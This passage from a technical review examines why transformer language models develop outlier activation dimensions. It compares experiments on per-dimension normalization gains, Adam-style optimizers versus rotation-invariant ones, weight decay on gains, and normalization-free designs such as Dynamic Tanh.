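in which one learned number $\alpha$ multiplies every coordinate. This also removes the mean subtraction and the biases. The training losses of the two models differed slightly at first, but within about a billion tokens they agreed to within noise. The activations of the model without gains had tails as heavy as the original's, or slightly heavier.

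In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found outliers in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that had no per-dimension gains. They used Adam to train GPT-2 models with a single-scale norm and no biases in the linear layers. The table gives the kurtosis of each token's coordinates in the residual stream, with the mean subtracted, and the largest magnitude. Both are averaged over layers and exclude the first token.

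| Parameters | Width | Kurtosis | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 77.9 | 267 |
| 130 million | 768 | 141.5 | 1,015 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 161.8 | 3,801 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 351.9 | 7,051 |

This kurtosis cannot exceed the width, and each value in the table is 15% to 18% of the width. The rise in kurtosis with model size may therefore reflect the wider stream rather than a stronger concentration in a few coordinates.

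Kaul and colleagues also report that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier coordinates, such as the rows of the output matrices that write to them, so a network without gains can evidently produce outliers with its ordinary weights.

He and colleagues removed the single scale as well. The resulting pre-norm model had no learned parameters in its normalization layers, and it had the highest kurtosis of the designs they compared.

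Gains did make some difference in Kaul and colleagues' shorter runs with Adam, where replacing RMSNorm's gains with a single scale lowered the kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model from 230 to 140. The three groups disagree about whether removing gains makes outliers larger or smaller, but all found large outliers without gains.

### Rotating the model

A single-scale norm has a second use, because it lets an experimenter rotate the whole network. Because a rotation $R$ leaves the root mean square unchanged,

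$$\mathrm{Norm}(Rx)=\alpha\,\frac{Rx}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}=R\,\mathrm{Norm}(x).$$

Rotating before the norm gives the same result as rotating after it. Per-dimension gains break this equality unless they are all the same.

Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the residual stream of their trained single-scale model and adjusted its matrices to compensate. The test loss, about 3.02 for the baseline, changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. The trained network therefore does not depend on its features lying along particular coordinates. The result is also evidence against Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein's suggestion that limited numerical precision makes it useful to keep features of different sizes in separate coordinates.

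Two further models were trained with built-in rotations. The "shared rotation" model applied the same fixed random rotation whenever a block read from the stream, and its transpose whenever a block wrote to it, so the stream and the blocks' weights used different coordinates. The "independent rotations" model used a separate random rotation for every read and every write, so no two blocks shared coordinates. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline.

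| Model | Tails in the stream | Tails in the blocks' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Heavy | Heavy (the same coordinates) |
| Shared rotation | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | About as heavy as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Slight, mostly in early layers |

The outliers appeared in the coordinates that the weights used. With a shared rotation, they disappeared from the stream's coordinates but reappeared at the input of the feed-forward blocks, just after the rotation. With independent rotations, they almost vanished there too. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has only a small effect and that large outliers need many layers working in the same coordinates.

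Kurtosis can't detect a huge feature in a random direction in these runs. Such a feature would spread over all the coordinates and give a kurtosis of about 3, the same as an ordinary vector. The rotation experiments therefore explain why outliers line up with coordinates, but not why the network has such large features at all.

### Adam treats coordinates separately

Once the gains are gone, the main remaining part of the system that distinguishes one coordinate from another is the optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$), and changes the weight by

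$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of weights with large gradients.

This makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1. Adam's first step subtracts about $\eta$ from both. If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.19, −2.05), and Adam subtracts about $\eta\,(1, −1)$. Rotated back, that step is $\eta\,(1.41, 0)$, so the second weight does not move. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by one learning rate, takes the same step in both cases.

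Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam for this reason but did not train a model with another optimizer, and they acknowledge that some unidentified mechanism could be responsible. Kaul and colleagues did change the optimizer. All the models in the next table have 130 million parameters, a single-scale norm and no linear-layer biases. They also use softmax-1, a modified attention formula that adds 1 to the denominator of the usual softmax. This lets the attention weights sum to less than 1, so an attention block need not give weight to irrelevant tokens.

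| Optimizer | Training steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp also divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, and it produced outliers. Neither version of SGD produced large outliers. SGD with momentum has the best perplexity in the table only because it trained eight times as long. In a separate run of 320,000 steps, a matching Adam model reached a perplexity of 22.7.

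The SGD models might then lack outliers simply because they had learned less. OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed themselves, is a better comparison because it trains about as well as Adam. It works in four steps:

1. Multiply the gradient $g$ of each parameter by a fixed random rotation $Q$.
2. Compute Adam's running averages from $Qg$ instead of $g$.
3. Calculate Adam's step from these averages.
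4. Multiply the step by $Q^{\top}$ to rotate it back, and update the parameter.

OrthoAdam changes the coordinates in which Adam rescales the gradient but leaves the network unchanged. With it, the kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, while the perplexity rose by only 0.2.

The 1.4-billion-parameter runs suggest that OrthoAdam shrank the large feature as well as turning it away from the axis. A value of 7,051 spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates would leave 156 in each, but with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together, the largest magnitude after the first token was 132. Softmax-1 probably contributed little to this, since it lowered the corresponding figure only from 1,015 to 968 in the 130-million-parameter model.

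In the longer runs, outlier dimensions and massive activations also responded to different changes. In the 130-million-parameter model, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis at tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2, but at the first token only from 515 to 446. Softmax-1 alone reduced the first token's kurtosis to 175 but left the other tokens at 144. With both changes, the values were 10.1 and 7.3, and the perplexity was 22.8, almost the same as Adam's.

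Using different methods, He et al. reached a similar conclusion about optimizers. They trained gain-free pre-norm models with two coordinate-wise optimizers, AdamW and AdaFactor, and then with versions of both that work in rotated coordinates, where the rotation is computed from the gradients rather than drawn at random. The rotation reduced outliers with both optimizers. A lower learning rate also reduced them, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's steps less dependent on each weight's gradient history.

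These weaker adjustments can slow training in large models. In a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm layers and optimizers such as Adam.

### Gains matter more once the optimizer has changed

Kaul and colleagues also restored the gains while keeping OrthoAdam. The table compares three normalization layers under both optimizers. All runs use softmax-1 and have no biases in the linear layers.

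| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm with per-dimension gains | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| Single-scale norm | 140.0 | 3.0 |

Changing only the optimizer or only the norm did not remove the outliers. The kurtosis fell to 3 only when both the gains and Adam's coordinate-wise scaling were removed. This is the strongest evidence that gains can cause outliers in a pre-norm model. Kaul and colleagues measured the residual stream, which a pre-norm gain never multiplies, so the gains must have acted through training. They may have done so by scaling the gradients of the weight columns they feed, which gives each coordinate its own learning speed.

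However, these are single values with no estimate of variation between seeds, and they do not separate the first token from the rest. In the same series, a model with a single-scale norm, OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax has a kurtosis of 323, most of which probably comes from the first token, judging by the longer runs. Some of the 381 in the table could likewise come from a massive activation instead of an outlier dimension.

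Results from He and colleagues suggest that gains need not restore outliers in full. They trained 125-million-parameter OPT models on books and Wikipedia, using LayerNorm with gains. The average kurtosis across layers was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, which runs AdamW in coordinates derived from the gradients. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so 5.1 does not rule out an outlier. At width 768, one coordinate about 8 times as large as all the others would give 5.1, and one about 17 times as large would give 61.4.

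The largest relevant experiment comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with the Llama architecture and combined three changes. The first is Muon, an optimizer that treats each gradient matrix as a whole. It writes the matrix as $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction, and then sets all the strengths to 1:

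$$U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\mapsto\;UV^{\top}.$$

If we rotate the gradient, this update rotates with it, so Muon does not favour particular coordinates.

The second change is a norm with a single scale. The third is a pair of learned matrices, one after the embedding and one before the final prediction. Park and colleagues added them because they still train the embeddings with Adam, which is faster for such large tables. The first matrix mixes the embedding's coordinates before they enter the residual stream, much like the rotations of Elhage and colleagues, so an outlier in the embedding table need not become an outlier in the stream. After training, this matrix can be merged into the embedding table.

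The table gives the results after 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. The last column gives perplexity after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits.

| Optimizer | Single-scale norm | Embedding matrices added | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 100,000 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | No | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 |
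| Muon | No | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 934.3 |
| Muon | Yes | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 43.3 |
| Muon | No | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 99.7 |
| Muon | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Removing the gains clearly lowers excess kurtosis further after a switch to Muon. Muon alone lowered it by only 13%. Replacing the gains with a single scale then reduced it about 24-fold, from 1,575 to 67. With the embedding matrices in place, the same replacement reduced it from 703 to almost zero. Using Muon for every matrix, including the embeddings, still left it at 361 when the model had gains. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, also judges Muon insufficient without the other two changes.

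The ablation lacks one important combination, Adam with a single-scale norm. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues had already tested it in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that outliers persisted. The results suggest that Adam's coordinate-wise scaling and the gains can each sustain outliers without the other. Removing only one can therefore appear to have no benefit, which would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no benefit from removing the gains while Park and colleagues saw a large one.

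It is less clear how much of the 24-fold reduction happened in the residual stream. Park and colleagues plot activations at the inputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. If they also measured kurtosis there, after the gain, removing the gains would change the measured values even if the residual stream stayed the same. This doubt does not apply to the final model's excess kurtosis of 0.04, because a single scale multiplies every dimension equally and leaves kurtosis unchanged.

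Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full combination on one trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers. Training took about 2% longer than with Adam. At 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Its attention still concentrated on a few tokens, but without massive activations. Ordinary softmax therefore does not always bring back large values once the gains and Adam's influence are removed, although it seemed to in the experiments by Kaul and colleagues.

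### What the gains contribute to the loss

Removing per-dimension gains did not clearly worsen results in any of these comparisons, provided that one learned scale remained. Elhage and colleagues reported losses that were equal to within noise. In the Adam runs by Kaul and colleagues, perplexity was 26.6 both with and without RMSNorm's gains. Under OrthoAdam, it was 26.7 with them and 26.8 without. In the ablation by Park and colleagues, the models without gains did slightly better, with a perplexity of 11.2 instead of 11.4 and a benchmark average of 41.8 instead of 41.5.

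Removing the last learned scale is riskier. Park and colleagues first tried a norm with no learned parameters. With one choice of fixed scale, the activations were so small early in training that the model learned slowly. Fixing the scale at 1 instead made training unstable later. They concluded that the network needs to adjust the overall size of its activations during training, and that a single learned number is enough for this.

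They also cite He and colleagues as showing that a norm without learned parameters prevents outliers. This fits only that paper's runs with rotated optimizers. In its Adam-type runs, a model with such a norm had the highest kurtosis.

### The missing post-norm experiment

The models without gains described above are all pre-norm decoders, but the case against gains began with BERT, a post-norm encoder. A post-norm gain also scales the residual branch, so removing the gains from such a model would change what the network can compute as well as how it trains.

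None of the comparisons above includes a post-norm model trained without gains. He and colleagues found outliers in post-norm models, but the gain-free model they single out is pre-norm. The most direct test would train a BERT-style encoder twice with Adam, once with its usual gains and biases and once with a single-scale norm, and measure the stream before and after each normalization layer. If outliers of similar size formed in both models, BERT's unusual gains would be a response to the outliers or would adjust their size, rather than cause them.

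## How training sets the gains, and what weight decay on them does

Outliers can form without gains, but trained models often have unusual gains at their outlier dimensions, partly because the gradient of a gain depends on the size of its coordinate.

### The gradient of a gain

For token $t$ and coordinate $i$, a normalization layer outputs $y_{t,i}=\gamma_i z_{t,i}+\beta_i$, where $z_{t,i}$ is the normalized value. Let $\delta_{t,i}=\partial L/\partial y_{t,i}$ be the error signal, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with this output. All tokens share the same gain and bias, so both gradients are sums over tokens:

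$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_i}=\sum_t \delta_{t,i}\,z_{t,i},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}=\sum_t\delta_{t,i}.$$

With equal error signals, a coordinate whose normalized values are 20 has a gain gradient 20 times as large as one whose values are 1. Training can therefore change the gain of a large coordinate more, in either direction. This suggests that outlier dimensions will have unusual gains, but not necessarily large ones. The very small gains at BERT's dimension 381 and at coordinate 304 of the Qwen team's model are consistent with this.

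Equal error signals are a strong assumption. In a pre-norm model, the next block's weights determine how much its errors depend on each coordinate, so a coordinate with a small weight column has a weak error signal.

If an outlier has nearly the same normalized value $c$ at every token, its gain gradient is about $c$ times the gradient a bias would have. The coordinate then adds almost the same vector to the next matrix product for every token, and the gain sets that vector's size. RMSNorm has no bias, so a steady outlier could substitute for one.

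### Adam removes most of the difference in speed

Under plain gradient descent, a gain whose gradient is 20 times as large as another's moves 20 times as fast. Adam's scaling damps large gradients (*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, 2026), so if both gradients are steady, both gains move by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step.

Under Adam, a gain moves fastest when its gradient keeps the same sign from step to step. A gradient that alternates between 1.1 and −0.9 has an average of 0.1 and a typical size of about 1, so the gain moves about a tenth as fast as it would under a constant gradient. A coordinate's large size does not by itself make its gradient more consistent.

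The argument still partly holds, because equal steps in the gains have unequal effects. Changing a gain by $\eta$ changes the layer's output by $\eta z$, where $z$ is the normalized value, so the change is 20 times as large when $z$ is 20 as when it is 1.

### The balance between a gain and its weights

Gains and weights also constrain each other during training. Take a norm without biases that feeds only linear layers, as in a pre-norm model with RMSNorm. Let $w_j$ be the stacked weight column that reads coordinate $j$. The loss depends on the gain and the column only through their product $u_j=\gamma_jw_j$. With $g_j=\partial L/\partial u_j$, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) gives

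$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dt}=-g_j\cdot w_j,\qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt}=-\gamma_jg_j .$$

Both squared sizes then change at the same rate:

$$\frac{d\gamma_j^2}{dt}=\frac{d\lVert w_j\rVert^2}{dt}=-2\gamma_j\,g_j\cdot w_j .$$

The difference $\gamma_j^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ therefore stays constant, and the gain and its column grow or shrink together. Suppose a gain of 1 feeds the query, key and value matrices, each of size $d\times d$, and the weights start with variance $1/d$. The squares of the column's entries across the three matrices sum to about 3, so the difference is −2. If the gain fell to 0.004, the column's norm would fall from 1.73 to 1.41, so the column could not grow to cancel the small gain.

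How far a gain can fall depends heavily on the starting weights. If their standard deviation is 0.006 at width 768, the column's squares sum to only 0.08, and a positive gain could never fall below 0.96.

Adam breaks this balance. For example, with a gain of 1, a column $w = (3, 4)$ and a gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ with respect to their product, a plain gradient step reduces both $\gamma^2$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ by $6.8\eta$ to first order. Adam's first step instead subtracts about $\eta$ from the gain and from each weight, which reduces $\gamma^2$ by about $2\eta$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ by about $14\eta$.

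*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in the matrix that produces a model's predictions. Plain gradient steps leave the average of the matrix's rows unchanged, but Adam scales each parameter's step separately, which makes the average drift.

Weight decay also breaks the balance. If decay of strength $\lambda$ acts on the weights but not on the gains, gradient flow becomes

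$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\gamma_j^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2\right)=2\lambda\lVert w_j\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive, so size moves from the weights to the gains over time. If decay acts on both equally, the difference shrinks towards zero instead.

Developers usually decay only the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model trained with weight decay on everything except biases and RMSNorm gains. The gains start at 1, except those of the output norms. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open mixture-of-experts model, instead describes decaying all parameters, including the gains, for simplicity.

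### Weight decay on the gains of OPT models

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) trained pre-norm OPT models with 125 million parameters on books and Wikipedia, with and without weight decay on the LayerNorm gains. They also tried both settings with gated attention, using one gating factor per attention head and token.

The table gives averages over two training runs for each design. The largest magnitude and the kurtosis are for the outputs of attention layers. The kurtosis exceeds the model's width of 768, so it must have been computed over values from many tokens.

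| Attention | Decay on gains | Perplexity | Largest magnitude | Kurtosis | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 15.84 | 339.6 | 1,777 | 21.18 |
| Standard | Yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
| Gated | No | 15.50 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 16.25 |
| Gated | Yes | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |

With standard attention, weight decay on the gains reduced the largest magnitude almost fourfold and raised perplexity by 0.12. With four versions of gated attention, it reduced the largest magnitude four- to fivefold. The increase in perplexity was small in all five comparisons, between 0.05 and 0.12.

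The kurtosis with standard attention did not fall. Kurtosis does not depend on overall scale, so decay may have shrunk ordinary values along with the outliers. The perplexity after 8-bit rounding did not improve either, as it would have if the outliers had become smaller relative to the other values. However, both measurements are noisy. With decay, the standard deviation was 1,460 for the kurtosis and 16.6 for the 8-bit perplexity.

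Other runs confirm that the kurtosis can be high even when the largest magnitude is low. With decay on the gains and a modified softmax that can give some tokens exactly zero attention, the largest magnitude was as low as 63 while the kurtosis was almost 20,000.

Seen this way, the result agrees with the experiments in which networks trained with Adam still formed outliers without per-dimension gains. In those experiments, neither removing the gains nor decaying them brought kurtosis close to the Gaussian value of 3. Decaying the gains pushes activations to be smaller, while using a single-scale norm adds no such push.

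Over the whole run, weight decay would shrink a gain with no gradient from 1 to $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over 2,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero at step 125,000, so the learning rates of all steps add up to 25. Multiplying that sum by the decay strength of 0.1 gives the 2.5 in the exponent.

Smaller gains could shrink the whole residual stream without much effect on predictions. If every gain fell to a quarter, the blocks would receive smaller inputs and tend to produce smaller outputs. If the embeddings shrank too, the next normalization would remove the difference in scale. This would explain a fourfold drop in the largest magnitude with little change in kurtosis or perplexity.

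Decay might instead have mainly affected the gains at the outlier dimensions, or changed training in some other way. Bondarenko and colleagues do not report the learned gains, so their data do not show which explanation is right. A change in the gains that the weight columns exactly offset cannot by itself explain the result, because it would leave the attention outputs unchanged.

Bondarenko and colleagues trace outliers to attention heads that must leave a token's vector unchanged. Such a head directs nearly all its attention to uninformative tokens with small value vectors, which requires large differences between attention scores. Because LayerNorm rescales its input, the previous feed-forward block has to output very large values to produce those differences.

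Their account concerns an outlier's size relative to the other coordinates, since LayerNorm removes overall scale, so it fits the table well. Gated attention gives a head another way to do nothing, and it lowered the kurtosis about 30-fold without decay on the gains. The kurtosis stayed high with decay alone, which doesn't provide that alternative.

### Zero-centred gains in Qwen3-Next

The Qwen team adopted decay on gains for a different reason. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the post introducing that model, reports that in Qwen3 "some layer norm weights become abnormally large". The post gives no figures and does not list the layers, but the remark appears in a discussion of query-key normalization, so the affected gains were probably those applied to queries and keys. This would also fit the gains of about 100 that Dong and colleagues found in Qwen models.

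Training may increase query and key gains in particular because larger gains can make attention more selective, whereas larger query and key matrices cannot. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) explains that rescaling weights that feed a normalization layer, such as these matrices, leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. At a head width of 64, attention scores are limited to 8 when all gains are 1 and to $8g^2$ when all gains are $g$, so gains of 3 raise the limit to 72.

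Query-key normalization sometimes uses one learned scale $g$ for the whole vector. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) shows that in that case, the part of the error signal that would lengthen or shorten the vector equals $g\,\partial L/\partial g$. The division in the normalization prevents the query and key weights from changing that length, so only the scale can change it.

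Qwen3-Next's remedy combines weight decay with a zero-centred RMSNorm, which the post credits to Google's Gemma:

$$y_i=(1+\omega_i)\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} .$$

The gain is $1+\omega_i$, and NVIDIA's code documentation for the model shows that the stored parameter $\omega_i$ starts at zero. Weight decay pulls $\omega_i$ towards zero, which pulls the gain towards 1. The company Ceramic AI argues that 1 is a more natural target than 0, because multiplying by 1 leaves a value unchanged.

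According to Raschka's *QK-Norm*, Qwen3-Next kept query-key normalization but switched it to the zero-centred form. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team reports using zero-centred gains in all RMSNorm layers of a later model, again to limit the gains' growth.

A small gain is stronger evidence of suppression under zero-centred decay than under ordinary decay. Ordinary decay pulls every gain towards zero, so a gain near zero may only mean that its gradient was weak. Zero-centred decay pulls gains towards 1, so a gain stays at 0.004 only if the gradient keeps pushing it down. If the Qwen team's model with that gain at coordinate 304 used zero-centred decay, training was actively suppressing the coordinate in the blocks' inputs.

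Weight decay towards 1 cannot push a gain below 1, which casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' explanation that weight decay caused Qwen3-Next's gains below 1. The gradients may have pushed the gains below 1, or the published plots may show the stored $\omega$ values, in which case a gain of 1 would appear as 0.

Even with the remedy, Qwen3-Next still has an outlier dimension, though it is far smaller than the one in Qwen3-235B. It is unknown how much weight decay contributed to the difference, because Qwen3-Next also has gated attention and many linear-attention layers.

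### Learning rates for gains

Adam usually changes a gain by no more than the learning rate at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly limits how far the gain can move. In the OPT runs, this limit would let a gain rise from 1 to at most about 26. The learning rate could therefore affect how extreme gains become.

Work on the learning rate of gains has focused on loss. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compared two schemes for adjusting training settings as a model gets wider. The standard scheme lowers all learning rates in proportion to width, while maximal update parameterization keeps the rates for LayerNorm parameters and embeddings constant. A wide matrix sums over many inputs, so many small weight changes can add up to a large change in its output, whereas a gain multiplies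 only one coordinate.

The schemes differ in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate for embeddings, while the LayerNorm learning rate made little difference. They did not measure outliers, so changing the gains' learning rate could still affect those.

### Gains in low-precision training

Learned gains can make training more stable. Chen and colleagues trained models at high learning rates to provoke spikes, or sudden rises in the loss. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding learnable RMSNorm gains greatly reduced the fast spikes from which training recovers. Models with gains still had slower, permanent failures. Rounding error in the final prediction matrix grew before these failures, and computing that matrix in 32-bit precision prevented them.

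They compared per-dimension gains with no learned parameters at all. Park and colleagues found that one learned number was enough to keep training stable, so the benefit may come from a learnable overall scale rather than separate gains.

Per-dimension gains can also destabilize training. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 1,000 language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters for *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. Many of the larger, longer runs diverged in formats where each block of 32 numbers shares one scale. Using a smaller test network, the team traced much of the problem to LayerNorm gains that had become too similar.

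The shared scale is a power of two set by the largest value in the block. In one common 8-bit format, the largest number that can be stored is 448. If the 32 gains in a block lie between 0.89 and 0.99, the scale is 1/512, and dividing by it gives values between about 456 and 507. These are all clipped to 448, so every gain becomes 448/512, or 0.875. The errors all have the same sign, so they do not cancel, and this biases the gradients.

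An outlier gain would prevent this error. If one gain in the block were 100, the scale would be 1/4, and a gain of 0.95 would be stored as about 0.94. Su and colleagues found the same clustering in language models, along with a smaller contribution from about 1% of activations. Training stabilized when they kept activations in 16-bit precision or used the low-precision format only in the forward pass.

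## Transformers without normalization layers

A single-scale norm removes the separate gains but still divides each token's vector by one number. Several groups have trained transformers without that division. Their models have much smaller outliers, but most also differ from ordinary transformers in other ways that could have the same effect.

### Dynamic Tanh keeps the gains and drops the denominator

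Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i .$$

Tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Each DyT layer learns a single number $\alpha$, which sets how large an input has to be before tanh flattens. DyT keeps LayerNorm's per-channel gains and biases but drops the normalization, whereas a single-scale norm still normalizes but uses one gain for all channels.

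Without a shared denominator, one coordinate cannot affect another. The table shows this for a vector of width 768 with one large coordinate and 767 coordinates at 1. All gains are 1, all biases are 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its usual starting value.

| Large coordinate in the stream | After RMSNorm | Others after RMSNorm | After DyT | Others after DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
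| 20 | 16.2 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 27.5 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so an outlier cannot shrink the others. The blocks also receive almost the same input whether a coordinate is 20 or 200. The slope of $\tanh(0.5x)$ at 20 is about four billionths, so the coordinate gets almost no gradient from the blocks that would make it grow further. DyT thus removes two possible reasons for outliers, the shared denominator and the benefit of a very large input.

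Zhu and colleagues got the idea for DyT by plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their outputs, before the gain and bias were applied. In the deeper layers of an image model, the points formed an S-shaped curve. Each token's points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of the token's values by the same number, but tokens with a wider spread of values have flatter lines. About 99% of the points fell in the nearly linear middle of the curve, and the extreme points came from only a few coordinates. The shape that DyT imitates therefore comes partly from outlier dimensions.

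The bounded function is essential. When Zhu and colleagues left out tanh and kept only $\alpha$, the gains and the biases, an image classifier reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged.

They also trained four Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens each. DyT's final loss was 0.01 higher than RMSNorm's in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. To get these results, they added a learned scale after the embedding and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$. The best starting values were 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere at 7 billion parameters, and 0.2 and 0.05 at 70 billion.

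### The Qwen team's DyT runs

Qiu and colleagues measured outliers under DyT using the same 2-billion-parameter design as in their other experiments. They had much more trouble training with DyT. It diverged quickly at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, so they tried four rates for each DyT model and reported the best one.

| Normalization | Gated attention | Gate after the layer | Learning rate | Peak stream value | Final loss |
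|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | No | No | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DyT | No | No | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| RMSNorm | Yes | No | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| DyT | Yes | No | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| RMSNorm | Yes | Yes | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT | Yes | Yes | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

Replacing RMSNorm with DyT reduced the peak from about 6,000 to 73 and raised the loss by 0.252. (The paper gives 0.259, which is the gap to the RMSNorm model with gated attention.) Plain DyT converged only at the lowest of the four learning rates. With both kinds of gate, the gap to the matching RMSNorm model shrank to 0.018, and the loss was only 0.005 above that of the RMSNorm model without gates.

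The gate after the layer lowered the loss by 0.072 under DyT but by only 0.006 under RMSNorm. This is consistent with networks benefiting from rescaling a token's coordinates and RMSNorm already letting them do so. With the gate, the peak of DyT's outliers rose from 32 to 53.

The lower learning rate could explain part of the drop in the peak. He and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce outliers in several designs, and plain DyT was trained at less than an eighth of the baseline's rate. The comparison with gated attention is fairer, because the learning rates differ only by a factor of about two and the peaks by a factor of almost 90. In He and colleagues' OPT models, raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 increased a pre-norm model's kurtosis only from 46.7 to 61.4. Kurtosis and peak size are different measures, but the learning rate probably accounts for only a small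 part of the difference in peaks.

Qiu and colleagues could test this directly by reporting the peak of their DyT model with gated attention at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043. The model also trained stably at that rate, but they report its peak only at 0.002, where it performed better. An RMSNorm model trained at 0.0005 would be another useful control.

Peak size also does not show how far an outlier stands above the other coordinates. RMSNorm ignores the overall size of the stream, so all its values can grow together. DyT works well only if typical values stay near $1/\alpha$ or below, which creates pressure during training to keep the whole stream small. If typical values in the DyT model were around 0.5, a peak of 73 would still be almost 150 times as large. The ratio of the peak to the median, or the kurtosis, would show how extreme the outliers are relative to the other coordinates.

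The loss results also conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose DyT models matched RMSNorm almost exactly at much larger sizes. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that, at a width of 2,048, $\alpha$ should start at 1.0 in attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates. If well-tuned DyT really matches RMSNorm at 70 billion parameters, then rescaling through outliers cannot be essential for training, contrary to the title of Qiu and colleagues' paper. It could still be useful in models trained at high learning rates.

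### The Outlier Protected block

He and colleagues removed the normalization layers from the stream without putting a bounded function in their place. In their Outlier Protected block, attention and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream directly, with no per-dimension gains and no division. Three other changes take over what the norms did for training:

1. The model multiplies each block's output by a number below 1 before adding it to the stream. This number is on the order of one over the square root of the model's depth, and it keeps the stream from growing too fast at the start of training.
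2. Query-key normalization limits the attention scores. Without a limit, scores can become so large that each token attends to only one other token, a known cause of unstable training. He and colleagues found that their block trained unstably without some such limit.
3. Optionally, a single number rescales the inputs to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function.

The block therefore still contains normalization, but only on queries and keys. He and colleagues also removed the final norm before the prediction.

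Outlier Protected models trained on books for up to 4.2 billion tokens performed as well as pre-norm models with LayerNorm. Perplexity was 18.9 against 19.1 for pre-norm at 100 million parameters, and the two designs tied at 320 million (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9). At 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis in the worst layer peaked above 1,000 in the pre-norm model, while in the Outlier Protected model it rose slowly during training to a maximum of around 20. At 7 billion parameters, after 6 billion tokens, the two models had matching losses, but peak kurtosis was below 10 in the Outlier Protected model and above 600 in the pre-norm model.

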